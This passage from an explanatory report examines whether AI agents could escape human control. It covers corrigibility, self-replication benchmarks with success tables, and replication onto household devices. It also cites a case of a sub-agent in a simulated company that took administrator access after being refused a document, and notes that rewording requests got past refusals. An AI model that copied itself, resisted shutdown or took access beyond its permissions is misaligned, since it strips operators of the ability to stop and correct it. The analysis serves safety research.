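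Soares and colleagues doubt that a penalty for creating unstoppable agents would solve the problem, because a capable agent would have a reason to look for actions the penalty's wording doesn't cover. It might, for instance, hand the work to an existing program that does not count as a new agent. Requiring stop controls above all else fails too, since the agent could use all its resources rechecking them. They leave open how much an agent should sacrifice to keep its sub-agents stoppable. A decade later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reported little progress on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

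The proof applies to an idealised agent that maximises an explicit utility function. Developers do not write such a function for today's language-model agents, so the proof does not show what those agents will do. But developers face a similar trade-off, because stop controls, such as the progress signals in Khan's tests, take extra work to build.

### Why one corrigible agent is not enough

Even if every agent met the condition, operators could still lose control of the population. The condition covers agents that an agent creates, but not existing agents to which it sends work. It also doesn't cover queued messages or scheduled jobs, because they are not agents. An obedient agent stops only if somebody knows it exists and tells it to stop. Soares and colleagues also assume a single group of programmers, whereas the data agent in the quarterly report may work for both the manager and the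 head of personnel. If one tells it to stop and the other tells it to continue, corrigibility does not determine whom it should obey.

Shutdowns can also make a rare failure more common. Suppose a faulty setting keeps ten of 1,000 agents from obeying stop commands. A stop command leaves only those ten running. If they create sub-agents with the same setting until there are 1,000 agents again, none will obey the next command.

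Reid and colleagues describe problems in populations of agents, including agents that replicate or take over shared infrastructure, as counterparts of the malfunctions that safety researchers study in single systems. They also cite an international scientific assessment, backed by more than 30 countries, which found that failures by agents pose distinctive risks because people have fewer chances to intervene. Interactions between agents add to the risks.

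A company can rely less on its agents' cooperation by enforcing limits from outside the agents. Zhu and Wang designed their ledger on the assumption that an adversary controls every agent, including its code and planning, so the ledger does not depend on agents obeying stop commands. External enforcement is probably a better foundation than corrigibility for the systems companies run now, but the limits would no longer apply to an agent that copied itself to a machine outside the company.

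### Whether models can copy themselves and keep running

Starting a sub-agent is much easier than self-replicating. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working copy on other machines without human supervision. The copy must include the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the software that runs it. A typical sub-agent has no weights of its own and sends requests to a model provider, which can refuse them.

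RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, breaks self-replication into separate tasks, such as passing identity checks, buying computing power, obtaining weights and maintaining access to a machine. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them. Success rates on separate tasks overstate how often a model could complete the whole process. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13% of the time.

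Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research tested the whole process in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, find login credentials there and install a working model. With the Qwen models, which anyone can download, the first agent passed the credentials to a sub-agent that copied the weights. The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

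| Model doing the work | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, copying itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
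| Qwen3.6-27B, copying itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

Air and colleagues emphasise the rates that exclude refusals, which are the better measure of ability. The rates for all attempts are closer to what would happen if someone simply asked, although rewording the request sometimes got around a refusal.

Many runs failed at the handover to a sub-agent. The larger Qwen model gained full control of the server in 30 runs, but the sub-agent started in only 15 of them and finished in nine. Failures after that point usually came from running out of working memory or from slow transfers, which better software could probably fix. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen model needed only one prompt to copy itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

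Several steps were missing or easier than in real life. Each server had one simple flaw and no further defences, and stored login details where real applications rarely expose them. The prompt also named the target, which had the expensive processors the model needed. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest that this bottleneck may ease in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic. They tested models small enough to run on cheap household devices, such as television boxes. One with nine billion parameters (adjustable numbers) got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and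 stronger models completed a simplified version of the whole process. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to do the same by the end of 2026 if they improve at their past rate. The number of copies might take days to double, but they could not all be shut down from one place.

These experiments measure what models can do, not how often they try it unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute found no evidence of spontaneous attempts at self-replication. Air and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when under operational pressure with access to a computing cluster. Both findings can be true, because a model that must keep a service running may copy itself to do its job. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses a similar set-up, in which an automated process periodically shuts down some of the agent's services. In this situation, a task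 with poorly defined limits could lead an agent to replicate even if it has no general goal of survival.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies on whether they measured the right thing, covered it fully and would apply outside the laboratory. It rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall and autonomous replication "speculative", because the two studies of replication pointed in opposite directions. These ratings describe the strength of the evidence, not how likely either outcome is. The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it misses most of the progress in the table above. But newer tests might not raise the ratings much, because no study scored highly on realism, and a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities could be irresponsible to run.

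The Singapore Consensus, published in August 2026, still describes current capabilities as insufficient for loss of control. This conclusion relies on an assessment whose evidence ends in 2025, but Air and colleagues' results do not contradict it, because copying a model to an undefended server is only one part of escaping human control. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped using autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards.

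### Objections and replies

Models need computing power, and providers can cut it off. This is a strong objection for agents that use a commercial model, because a sub-agent cannot plan anything once the provider refuses its requests, however many passwords it has. The provider must still recognise which requests to refuse, which is harder if the agent uses another customer's key. The objection is weaker for models that anyone can download, since each copy can run without a provider. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes agents that treat every machine as disposable and move their keys and memory to new ones. They can persist if

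```
rate of starting new copies > rate at which defenders remove them
```

Air and colleagues report that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If one agent made an attempt every hour and 6% succeeded, it would make about 14 copies in ten days, even if those copies made none of their own. That assumes it never ran out of easy targets, which is unrealistic. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the threat as less novel than it seems, and malicious programs have copied themselves between computers for decades. Unlike these programs, Zhou and Freeman say, an AI model could work out by itself how to use an unfamiliar device.

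The second objection is that tokens expire. This largely defeats premise 2 where organisations use short-lived tokens and check the original grant at each renewal. But expiry does not remove accounts an agent has created or permanent keys it has found. Arrakis's count of never-expiring keys also suggests that many companies do not follow the good practice this objection assumes.

Companies have accumulated untracked accounts for decades. These accounts have led to break-ins and outages but not to a catastrophe, which is a good reason to doubt that they are enough to cause one. The counterargument is that agents search for old credentials far more persistently than people do. The Hugging Face intrusion supports this, but it also ended without lasting loss of control. Past experience is therefore a weaker guide than it used to be, though it is still evidence against the most extreme predictions.

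Finally, no published incident clearly shows an agent deliberately building up access through sub-agents. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion were peers, not sub-agents. The nearest example is from Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, which describes a sub-agent in a simulated company that was refused a document. It then gained administrator access, although nobody had told it to break in. It was trying to finish one task, not to accumulate access for later. Poor logs could hide a real case, but missing records are not evidence of one, so this objection stands.

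### A slow version and a sudden one

In the sudden version of loss of control, agents use wide access to cause serious harm within hours or days, before anyone can withdraw it. A malfunction could cause this if the agents controlled something critical. If the agents kept going for weeks while people tried to stop them, the cause would more likely be misaligned goals or a person directing them. The agents would also need to keep running after their operators cut them off, which is why the replication tests matter. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this in simplified settings, but nobody has shown the parts working together against real defenders.

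Control could also be lost slowly, without any agent resisting. Uuk and colleagues describe a "passive" loss of control, in which competition and trust in AI lead people to delegate important decisions until effective oversight is no longer practical. Something similar can happen with access. Suppose the company keeps its reporting agents for five years. Other teams connect payroll, tax filings and supplier payments to the data agent's service account, and the people who made those connections leave. An administrator could still disable the account in seconds but would not know what would stop working. If each connection has a 2% chance of being critical, the chance that at least one of 50 is critical is 64%. The company then leaves the account active because it can't risk interrupting a critical process.

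The slow version is much more likely because it only requires that premises 1 to 3 hold and that stopping the agents would be very disruptive. Companies already leave unknown accounts alone for this reason. Uuk and colleagues exclude passive loss of control from their grading, so their "weakly plausible" rating does not apply to the slow version. The slow version would usually be less severe, since one company can rebuild its systems at some expense. The harm would be greater if many banks, hospitals or power companies depended on similar agents and had to stop them at the same time.

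A slow loss of control could also make a sudden one worse. If an agent that runs payroll started behaving dangerously, managers might spend hours deciding whether to stop it while it kept its access. A company can shorten that delay by scheduling a few hours with important agents disabled, finding out what fails and arranging another way to do that work. This would make the company more willing to switch off the agents it still controls, though it would not stop an agent that already had copies elsewhere.
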